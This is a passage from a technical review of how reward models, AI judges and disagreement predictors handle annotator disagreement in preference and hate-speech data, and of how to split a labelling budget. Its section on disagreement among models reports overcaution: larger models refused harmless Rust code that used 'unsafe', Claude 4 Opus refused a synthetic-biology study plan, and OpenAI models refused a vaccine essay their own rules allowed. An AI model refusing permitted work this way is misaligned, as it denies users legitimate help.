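Training on every annotation made no difference, which is more surprising because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. A possible explanation is that the model has to predict votes on pairs it has never seen, using what it has learned about good answers. If it has learned that most people like detail, it will predict a clear win for a long answer over a short one, even though length is the most common thing people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

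AI judges did no better. The team gave one the instructions used for Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, and counted how often it declared a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on one and on 73.8% of diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the rate was somewhat lower for diverging pairs (57.3%, compared with 64.6%), but it was 65.0% for the sharply divided ones. The judge called more ties when people did, so it could recognise two equally good answers, but disagreement among annotators did not reliably lead it to call a tie.

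Its verdicts on disputed pairs were also lopsided. When one answer complied with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly stated it couldn't comply lost 71%. The annotators had split on these pairs, so a developer who took the judge's confidence as a sign of consensus would unknowingly adopt one side's view.

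### Predicting a spread instead of a score

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is to train a reward model that predicts how judgments vary. Their mean-variance model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as if each annotator's score for the answer came from a bell curve. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

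The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one answer will probably like a very similar one. In training, the team sets ρ according to the share of annotators who called a tie. The team counts a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learns by matching its predicted share of each verdict to the actual votes.

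This lets the model distinguish a tie from a dispute. Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie, while 24% will significantly prefer one answer and 24% the other. A Bradley-Terry model can only give a preference probability of 0.5 in both cases.

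To flag disputes, the team calculates |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with the weight λ tuned on separate pairs. The value is low when the spread is large compared with the gap between the means. This method gave an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted people's preferences about as accurately as ordinary models did. An earlier mean-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only wins and losses, reached 0.55 and 0.57 but predicted preferences much less accurately.

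The best detector, at 0.65, predicts the probability of each of the five helpfulness ratings instead of a bell curve. Its disagreement score is the probability of the lowest rating multiplied by the probability of the highest. If half of all annotators give an answer the lowest rating and half the highest, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, its maximum. If half give the second-lowest and half the second-highest, the score is 0, although they disagree. The score therefore measures polarisation rather than disagreement in general, though polarisation may be what a developer wants to find.

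An AUROC of 0.65 is better than guessing but of limited use. Suppose that 15% of pairs are sharply divided, as in HelpSteer2, and that a developer collects extra votes on the 20% of pairs with the highest detector scores. If the scores of divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 26% of the selected pairs will be sharply divided, compared with 15% in a random selection. Roughly two thirds of the sharply divided pairs will not be selected.

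Zhang and colleagues applied this detector to WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores models' answers to prompts from real users. They ran it on answers from the five top-ranked models and averaged the five disagreement scores for each prompt. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. For six of these, a model asked the user to clarify, and that answer lost in five cases. Models were therefore marked down for policies that many people would defend, and Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

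This is a good use for a weak detector because a person reviews the flagged prompts before they are used, and 50 prompts don't take long to read. The 42% would be easier to interpret with a comparison figure for 50 randomly chosen prompts, which Zhang and colleagues don't give. Ranking prompts this way also requires answers from several models, while a predictor could work from the prompt's text alone.

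### Why wins and losses can't fix the spread

The earlier mean-variance method has a deeper problem than poor accuracy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that no number of win-or-lose votes can determine both the means and the spreads. Writing r for an answer's mean and s for its standard deviation, the predicted share of people who prefer A is

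P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the same constant to every r changes nothing. Neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. A gap of 1 with both spreads at 1 gives a probability of 0.76, and so does a gap of 10 with both spreads at 10.

This matters for choosing items because the multiplier can differ between prompts. Multiplying every spread by the same number would leave their ranking intact, but annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could be 1 for one prompt and 10 for the next without changing any predicted vote. Win-or-lose votes can therefore show that people split on a pair, but not the prompts on which their opinions are furthest apart, except through whatever the model carries over from similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues' graded votes avoid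 much of this problem because the fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale, which may be part of why their version did better.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two coarse labels for each answer, which they call anchors. One indicates whether the answer clears a low bar τ₁, and the other whether it clears a high bar τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing each bar, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard bell curve (z = Φ⁻¹(q)), then

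s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, the bars could be at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place an answer above the low bar and 16% place it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Each answer has two equations and two unknowns, the mean and the spread, so there is exactly one solution.

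With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, to between 78% and 82%, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry and 73% for the plain mean-variance model. On a second benchmark, with the same training data, one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The anchors also weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and the predicted spreads, which may mean the model had begun to distinguish how good a response is from how much people disagree about it.

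The predicted spread may still not measure disagreement among people. The proof assumes that the anchor labels come from the same varied judgments as the votes, but in the experiments they come from a single external reward model or AI judge, which gives each answer one score. These labels contain no information about how people differ, and part of the predicted spread may reflect how hard the scorer's ratings are to predict. The accuracy gains could also come from the extra labels themselves, since the models without anchors didn't receive them in any form. Fang and colleagues test accuracy, calibration and usefulness in training, but not whether the spread identifies the pairs people disagree about. A developer who wanted to use the spread to find those pairs could ask several people to mark each answer as bad, passable or good, which would supply the varied judgments the proof assumes.

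The spread can also come from the annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model noise as a property of the annotator instead of the answer, so that some people's choices follow the rewards closely and others' only loosely. They too note that it is difficult to estimate the rewards and the noise together. If a dataset has a few careless annotators and the model attributes all the noise to the answers, it will tend to predict a wide spread for the answers those annotators judged.

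### Scores with more than one peak

Even precise estimates of the mean and variance can describe a disagreement badly. If half of all annotators rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2. A bell curve with those values peaks at 2, even though no annotator gave that rating.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, borrow a technique from image generators to avoid assuming any particular shape. During training, they take a real rating r₀ and mix it with random noise ε,

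r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises. A small network sees the noisy rating and a language model's encoding of the prompt and answer, and learns to predict the noise. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times from different noise gives 32 ratings, and these can form two separate clusters if that is what the training data suggests.

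The team compared these samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. They measured how far, in rating points, the predicted ratings would have to shift on average to match the real ones. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every answer. For correctness, it was 0.85 compared with 1.02, though the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of distance. None of the baselines combined an answer-specific average with a fixed spread, so much of the advantage could come from predicting how good each answer is rather than how much people disagree about it.

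In a second test, which bears more directly on disagreement, Wang, He and colleagues counted how often the model's ratings for an answer fell into separate clusters. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Separate clusters are therefore more common where people disagree, but the false alarm rate is high. A developer who bought more judgments on every answer with separate clusters would find ratings at least two points apart on 53% of them, compared with about 43% of all answers. As a way to detect such gaps, the clusters have an AUROC of about 0.59, or 0.63 for telling answers with both low and high ratings from those within one point. That is close to what Zhang and colleagues achieved on pairs, with a much simpler model.

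HelpSteer2's small panels are a limitation here too, because some apparent false alarms may be real disputes that the panel missed, and some apparent disputes may be one annotator's mistake.

Wang, He and colleagues get better results when they use the samples to predict the model's own mistakes. When they set aside the 30% of comparisons the model was least certain about, its accuracy on RMB, another reward-model benchmark, rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. A developer could use this uncertainty to choose which of the reward model's verdicts a person should check. The gain is evidence that the model's uncertainty tracks its errors, but each comparison in this test has one accepted answer, so the result doesn't show whether people would disagree about the comparisons that were set aside.

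## Can disagreement be predicted before anyone has judged the item?

Disagreement can be partly predicted before anyone has judged an item, but much better for some judgments than for others. A disagreement predictor is a model that estimates from an item's content how widely people's judgments of it will vary. Such models are moderately good at predicting which social media posts will divide people over hate speech, but much worse at predicting which pairs of chatbot answers will divide people, which is what a developer collecting preferences needs to know.

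The distributional reward models described above are one kind of disagreement predictor. Others predict the level of disagreement directly from the text, imitate individual annotators, or ask a language model how people would split. A predictor can also skip human votes and look for items on which AI models disagree.

### Training on repeated ratings

The most direct method is to collect several judgments on each of a few thousand items, measure how much people disagreed about each one, and train a model to predict that measure from the text. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) did this on five datasets with RoBERTa, a small language model. Their measure of disagreement is one minus the majority's share of the judgments, so it is 0 when everyone agrees. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high when a model finds most of the right items and wrongly flags few others.

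| What people judged | Annotators per item | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a social media post is offensive | 3 | 66 |
| Whether a request on Wikipedia is polite | 5 | 57 |
| How many people would accept a rule of thumb about behaviour | 5 | 52 |
| Which of two actions is less ethical | 5 | 34 |
| Whether a Yelp review is positive, negative or neutral | 5 | 12 |

Wan and colleagues compare their models only with one another, so it isn't clear how much better they score than a model that predicts the same level of disagreement for every item. When they trained RoBERTa to predict only whether anyone would dissent, it predicted no dissent for every rule of thumb, even though its error shows that people had disagreed about 90% of them.

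Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict disagreement in three large datasets in which people had rated how offensive, hateful or toxic a text was. A fixed language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to use those numbers to predict either the variance of the ratings or the share of people who would give each rating, from which the variance can be calculated. The two approaches did about equally well. The best rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. A simpler model that treated every rating as a yes or a no reached 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29, so the finer detail in the ratings added little.

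These correlations probably understate how good the predictors are, because small panels give a noisy measure of disagreement. If one person in five would dissent on every item, some panels would still split and others wouldn't, purely by chance, so even a perfect predictor would have no correlation with the recorded votes. The correlation was highest for hate speech, where about 11 people had rated each text, compared with four or five in the other two datasets. That fits this explanation, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

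Variance also doesn't show whether people fall into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an opposition index,

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of people who give low, middling and high ratings. If six people rate a tweet on a scale from 0 to 2, and three choose 0 and three choose 2, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, its maximum. One tweet with exactly these ratings joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. If all six people choose 1, the index is 0.

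The predictors could distinguish texts with no opposition from texts with some, but they predicted an index of only about 0.4 for texts whose true index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts are too rare to learn from, that a few careless ratings can produce a high index, and that some of the opposition comes from the annotators' ideology or experience rather than from the text. The predictors also had trouble telling moderate from high variance, which affects a developer who only wants to rank the texts. Low estimates alone would not harm the ranking if the most divisive texts still came out on top.

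### Adding information about the annotators

If part of the disagreement comes from the annotators, it might help to give the predictor information about them. Two of Wan and colleagues' datasets recorded the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and either politics or education. The team added this information to the text in two ways. The first combined each item with the details of everyone who had judged it. The second made a separate copy of the item for each annotator and added only that person's details.

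Adding the whole panel's demographics to the text didn't improve predictions. F1 was 65 for offensive posts, compared with 66 for the text alone, and fell from 52 to 17 or lower for rules of thumb. Using a separate copy of the text for each annotator, with only that annotator's demographics, raised F1 to 86 for offensive posts and left it at about 50 for rules of thumb, though the average squared error fell sharply on both. Wan and colleagues conclude that demographic information helps to predict disagreement.

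There is reason to doubt that demographics caused the improvement. The model has to predict disagreement across the whole panel, so if demographics were responsible, the full list of members' details should have helped at least as much as the details of one member. Wan and colleagues mention another possible cause, that making a copy of each item for each annotator multiplies the training data. Every copy of an item also has the same correct answer, so if some copies were in the training set and others in the test set, the model could have recognised the text.

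Another approach is to learn how each annotator judges. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model with a shared part that reads the text and a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. Each head learns only from that person's labels, while the shared part learns from everyone's. The variance of the heads' predictions is the predicted disagreement. For example, if 6 of 18 heads predict that a post is hate speech, the variance is (6/18) × (12/18) ≈ 0.22.

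They tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Disagreement among the heads tracked human disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. The model still made some striking mistakes. Everyone who judged the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the heads did, so the model predicted an almost even split.

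Training the heads took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for an ordinary classifier and 158 for a separate model per annotator. But the heads need a lot of labels from each person. The Gab posts had only 18 annotators, who had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training examples, and some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had almost nothing to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids this by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group instead of each person. On several subjective tasks, this classified texts better than either models of individual annotators or majority votes.

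If the developer only wants to know how much people will disagree, the heads may be unnecessary. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model without heads to predict disagreement on the Gab posts, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. The heads also predict who will dissent, which a developer could use to invite the likely dissenters or to estimate how a different mix of the same annotators would vote.

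### Simulated panels

A model that imitates annotators can in principle predict how much a panel would disagree without anyone convening one. Wan and colleagues tried this with 140 invented profiles, one for each combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. They paired each profile with about 600 texts from each of their two datasets and compared the predicted disagreement. If the prediction stays about the same for every profile, they argue, the text itself is controversial (or uncontroversial), and if it varies a lot, the disagreement depends on who was asked. For the statement "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family", the annotators' recorded disagreement was 0.5, but the average prediction across the 140 profiles was 0.04, which suggests that the original panel was unusual.

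However, the real annotators in the two datasets were 82% and 89% white. The model had seen few judgments from most of the groups it was supposed to simulate, so its predictions may have been stable only because it had learned to ignore the profile.

Past judgments seem to be a better basis for a simulated panel. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams received four datasets with each annotator's labels. The teams had to predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would choose, or both. The three best teams overall predicted the individual annotators' labels first, then added them up to get the distribution.

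*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a language model whose prompt contains as many of one annotator's earlier labels as will fit, followed by the new item. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second with a similar method that used ten earlier labels per annotator (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The winning team found that including the earlier labels as examples produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. Demographic details did help another team, which used a smaller model without such examples, and nationality and ethnicity helped most.

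The winner improved modestly on a simple baseline in the largest dataset, where 506 people had judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. Its estimate of the share who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for a baseline that gave every item the most common distribution. (The competition reported the winner's error as a distance of 0.422 between the predicted and actual distributions, which for a yes/no label is twice the error in the share.) For individual annotators, the winner predicted the wrong label 29% of the time and the baseline 32%, and no other team significantly beat the baseline. A team that predicted the distribution directly, with no information about the annotators, tied with the winner on predicting the distribution. This agrees with what Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found on the Gab posts.

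The gains were larger on sarcasm, where the winner's error was about a third below the baseline's, and on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. But the leading systems for the paired questions used the annotators' written explanations, which don't exist until somebody has judged the item. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that every annotator in the test data appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these systems could predict how newly recruited annotators would vote.

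Even detailed descriptions of a person are apparently a poor substitute for that person's labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports an attempt to make language models imitate individual experts by giving them the experts' writing, including their dissertations, but the simulated experts gave much the same answers as one another.

### Asking a language model for the split

Most developers don't have thousands of items with repeated votes, and asking a general-purpose language model how people would split would be much cheaper. Ni and colleagues tested this in 60 setups, which combined five model sizes (from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a percentage, and prompts with or without five worked examples. The models received the same guidelines as the human annotators, plus an instruction to consider how culture and context might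 lead people to disagree.

The five datasets cover hate speech on Gab, whether Reddit posts express a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion (one dataset each), and preferences between chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. Ni and colleagues kept only items with at least four annotators, so that a single careless vote would matter less. For each dataset, they tested the models on 1,000 random items and on 200 strongly divided ones, where at least two people dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes.

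They scored the predictions in two ways. If p is the share of people who say yes to an item and p̂ is the predicted share, the variance correlation is the correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across items. The distributional distance is the average of |p − p̂|. The two measures can favour different models. Suppose that 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% has a distance of 0.07 but ranks the wrong item as more disputed. A model that predicts 15% and 40% has a larger distance, 0.09, but ranks the items correctly. The correlation matters more for a developer choosing which items to send to people.

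A developer can ask a model what percentage of annotators would call a post hate speech, or ask it ten times for the most likely label and count the answers. Asking for the percentage gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons and a smaller distance in 92.5%. With a 70-billion-parameter model on hate speech, for instance, the correlation was 0.34 for stated percentages and 0.07 for sampling. This is to be expected, because a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split should give the majority label all ten times, which looks like unanimity. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label itself, so a developer may already use it to get more accurate labels, but consistent answers don't reliably indicate that people agree.

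Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering improved the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement in 64% of comparisons. On strongly divided items, it brought predictions closer to the true split in 70%. Results differed for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives with chat models built on the same foundations, and on strongly divided items the R1 models came closer to the true split in only 18% of comparisons. Making them think for longer rarely helped.

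The team read 40 posts on which R1 and the corresponding chat model, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. In one post, the writer gloated about the left "freaking out" over a Supreme Court retirement. R1's reasoning was that the left isn't a protected group, while V3's was that people on the left might be offended. V3 had its own weaknesses, such as reacting to capital letters. For "DEFEND EUROPA", V3 predicted that 60% of the votes would be for hate speech and R1 predicted 30%, but nobody had called it hate speech.

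In the test on strongly divided items, a low distance shows mainly that a model tends to predict splits, not that it can identify which items are divided. The minority share in these items is always between a third and a half, so a predictor that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and setup. One of the small models that Ni and colleagues trained for comparison was off by only 9 points on strongly divided chatbot answers, although its variance correlation on random pairs was 0.003.

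On random items, where the model has to tell disputed items from agreed ones, the R1 models did not do significantly worse across all datasets combined. But they did significantly worse on chatbot preferences, so the warning about them still applies to developers who collect such preferences.

Larger models were better at predicting disagreement, but size helped less consistently than it did for predicting majority labels. Majority prediction improved with size in 87% of 30 settings, the variance correlation in 73%, and the distance on strongly divided items in 57%. Worked examples helped with hate speech in 80% of comparisons. They hurt with chatbot preferences, where they raised the correlation in only 27% of comparisons and never reduced the distance on random items.

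Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on human votes, using 2,000 items for each dataset except the chatbot preferences, which had 1,250. The table compares the best variance correlation from these trained models with the best from the language models, both on random items.

| Judgment | Small model trained on votes | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
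| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Preference between chatbot answers | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The trained models did better than the language models on four of the five datasets. The language models' figures are also slightly too high, since each is the best of 30 setups on the same test items. For chatbot preferences without worked examples, the averages were between 0.14 and 0.18.

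As a rough illustration, suppose actual and predicted disagreement both follow bell curves, and a developer sends people the fifth of items with the highest predicted disagreement. A random fifth would contain 20% of the most disputed fifth. The developer's selection would contain about 46% of them if the correlation is 0.55, about 30% if it is 0.23, and about 21% if it is 0.02. The best language model would therefore help somewhat in choosing pairs of chatbot answers, but it would still miss more than half of the most disputed ones.

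Votes on chatbot answers may still be useful training data despite the figure of 0.02. The small models were barely able to predict which answer people preferred, with an F1 of at most 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the best language model, and a model that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones is unlikely to predict when people will disagree about them. Larger reward models trained on the same dataset did better than chance at finding divided pairs. Disagreement about hate speech may be easier to predict because offensive words are often visible in the text, while a preference depends on comparing two long answers. Nobody seems to have tested how far a large model trained on many repeated votes could narrow this gap.

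All of Ni and colleagues' models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later evidence is mixed. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the spread of human and model judgments and proposes ways to correct the models' spread, which suggests that the gap remained. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) is more encouraging. Three people answered questions about court opinions and dissents, and the models could choose "unknown/hard to say". The less the annotators agreed, the less certain the models were. But for most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "hard to say" where an individual annotator gave a definite answer. A developer who treated every "hard to say" as a sign of dispute would probably flag many items that people agree on.

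### Disagreement among AI models

A developer can give the same items to several AI models and pick out those on which the models differ. This signal takes the fewest resources to collect, since it requires no human votes or predictions about people.

Disagreement among language models can be used to find items that are hard to label correctly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* compared labels from three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with expert labels for 825 utterances. The models' majority answer was most accurate when all three agreed, less accurate when only two agreed, and least accurate when all three differed. Models from different companies disagreed much more than models from the same company, so the main study used six models from six companies.

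Difficulty can overlap with human disagreement, but the two are different. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the earlier work on sorting texts into written categories, models disagreed more on the texts that divided people. One passage described threats to a country's survival, and it was unclear whether such language was enough to count as treating climate change as a security issue. The unclear category made the passage hard to classify for both people and models. This match between model and human disagreement may not hold for preferences.

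Oesterling and colleagues had language models label BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people had judged for safety. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples, even when they came from the same family. Earlier studies found that language models disagree less than people do on safety tasks, so people may be divided about an item even when the models agree on it.

In the largest study of disagreement among models, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in written rules. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.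 They then collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to more than 300,000 requests.

A language model measured disagreement by writing a scale for each request, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose a value to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and placing each of the 12 answers on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 positions, for whichever of the two values gives the larger result. If half the answers are at 2 and half at 5, the score is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

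The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, with three AI judges deciding by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they nearly agreed and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most, about 13 times as often. When very different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. For some requests, for example, refusing would violate the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering would violate a safety restriction. The judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. One judge accepted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omission made it inaccurate.

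This is good evidence that disagreement among models is worth looking at when a developer wants to improve a set of rules, but it is much weaker evidence about people. No annotators judged the requests or the answers, so the study can't show whether people would disagree about the same ones. The models also wrote their own answers instead of judging the same ones, which differs from disagreeing over a preference pair. Two models can answer differently even when nearly everyone would prefer the same answer.

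Some disagreements between models don't seem to reflect disagreement between people. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, but Claude 4 Sonnet provided one. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus. Several larger models refused to help with code that used "unsafe", a standard keyword in the programming language Rust with a misleading name, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. These refusals are worth fixing, but a panel of programmers would probably agree that they were mistakes.

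Models can also respond alike to a request that people might disagree about. All of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, so their disagreement score was low. The AI judges found that the refusals broke the rules, which tell the models to present any point of view on request and include a similar example about a tobacco company. People might well be split over whether the models should have written the essay, but a developer who used disagreement among those models to choose items for human feedback would not have asked people about this one.

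## How should a fixed number of judgments be divided among items and people?

A developer who has predicted how much people will disagree about each item still has to decide how many judgments to buy on each one, and from whom. For estimating an average, disputed items should get more judgments than settled ones, but typically only about twice as many. Putting most of the budget on disputed items makes the estimate much worse. For training a model, a developer using one well-known method buys no judgments on an item that divides people evenly if the model already predicts the split.

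### The square-root rule

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average approval rate of 100 answers and can afford 500 yes/no judgments. People split 95/5 on 80 of the answers and 50/50 on the other 20. If a share p_i of people approve of answer i and the developer collects n_i judgments on it, the estimate for that answer has an expected squared error, or variance, of p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. For the average over all 100 answers, the variance is

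V = (1/100²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i.

With five judgments on each answer, the sum is 80 × 0.0475/5 + 20 × 0.25/5 = 0.76 + 1.00 = 1.76, which gives a standard error of 1.33 percentage points.

One more judgment on an answer that already has n lowers the sum by roughly p(1 − p)/n². At five judgments each, that is 0.01 for a divided answer and 0.0019 for an agreed one, so moving a judgment from an agreed answer to a divided one helps. The benefit shrinks as the divided answers accumulate judgments. The division is best when an extra judgment would help equally everywhere, which means that p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i² has the same value for every answer. Each n_i must then be proportional to the square root of p_i(1 − p_i). With a total budget of B judgments,

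n_i = B × √(p_i(1 − p_i)) / Σ_j √(p_j(1 − p_j)).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier. Statisticians call the rule Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Neyman.

In the example, the square root is 0.218 for each of the 80 agreed answers and 0.5 for each of the 20 divided ones, so the total is 80 × 0.218 + 20 × 0.5 = 27.4. Each agreed answer should therefore get 500 × 0.218/27.4 ≈ 4 judgments, and each divided one 500 × 0.5/27.4 ≈ 9. The table compares this allocation with three other ways to divide the 500 judgments.

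| Division of the budget | Judgments per agreed answer | Judgments per divided answer | Variance compared with equal shares | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.33 |
| Proportional to √(p(1 − p)) | 4 | 9 | 86% | 1.23 |
| Proportional to p(1 − p) | 2.7 | 14.2 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 400 judgments on the divided answers | 1.25 | 20 | 187% | 1.81 |

The third row shows an easy mistake, which is to divide judgments in proportion to the variance rather than its square root. This gives exactly the same error as equal shares, whatever the mix of items. The last row is worse because the 80 agreed answers make up most of the average, and a single dissenting vote counts for a lot when an answer has only one or two votes. Judgments also come in whole numbers, so an average of 1.25 per agreed answer could mean one judgment for 60 of them and two for the other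 20. The variance is then about double that of equal shares.

### When the split is only a prediction

The 14% saving assumes that the developer knows which 20 answers are divided. Suppose a predictor flags 20 answers instead, and the developer collects nine judgments on each of these and four on each of the others. This beats equal shares only if at least 11 of the 20 flagged answers (55%) are divided. By the rough estimates given earlier, the best predictor of disagreement about hate speech would find about 46% of the most disputed fifth of items, and the best one for chatbot answers about 30%, both below the required 55%.

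A developer can reduce the damage by treating the flags as weak evidence. If 46% of the flagged answers are divided, the best allocation gives about 6.4 judgments to each flagged answer and 4.7 to each of the others, which cuts the variance by 2%. If 30% are divided, the best allocation cuts it by 0.3%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the rule on real data using predicted variances. One of their datasets, AttributedQA, records whether the evidence cited by each of 19 question-answering systems supports its answers. They sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten bins by an automatic score and used 250 human labels, one per answer. The baseline divided the labels in proportion to bin size. The alternative divided them in proportion to bin size multiplied by the standard deviation that the automatic scores implied. The alternative had a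 lower squared error than the baseline for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

The worst result came from an overconfident scorer. That system's automatic scores in the top bin were close to 1, which implied almost no variation, so the rule cut the bin from 25 labels to five. But people had found only 77% of those answers supported. For the system that gained most, the five lowest bins actually had no variation, so the labels were more useful in other bins.

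The rule helped less on preferences between chatbot answers, where the squared error ranged from 7% lower to 4% higher across eight combinations of dataset and AI judge. Knowing the variances perfectly would have cut the error by only 11% in the case that improved most. When Liu and colleagues made the predicted probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. They recommend starting with labels in proportion to bin size. That seems right for preference data, where the possible gain is small and a confident but wrong prediction can add more error than the rule removes.

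The rule can work better when a closer proxy is available. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small Qwen model to choose which questions to check when estimating a larger Qwen model's score on a knowledge test. The squared error was 83.7% of the error from uniform sampling, compared with 91.4% when labels were divided by group size alone. But those questions have correct answers, so the variation comes from the larger model's mistakes, not from disagreement among people.

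Another option is to estimate the variances from the first few judgments, as *TS-Neyman* does. Estimates from small samples can easily be wrong. The first two votes on an evenly divided item match half the time, so a developer who stopped after two matching votes would treat half of such items as settled. Liu and colleagues tried learning the division from a first round of labels, then adjusting it towards the division based on scores. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with using scores alone. On preferences, it improved on proportional shares in only one of the eight combinations.

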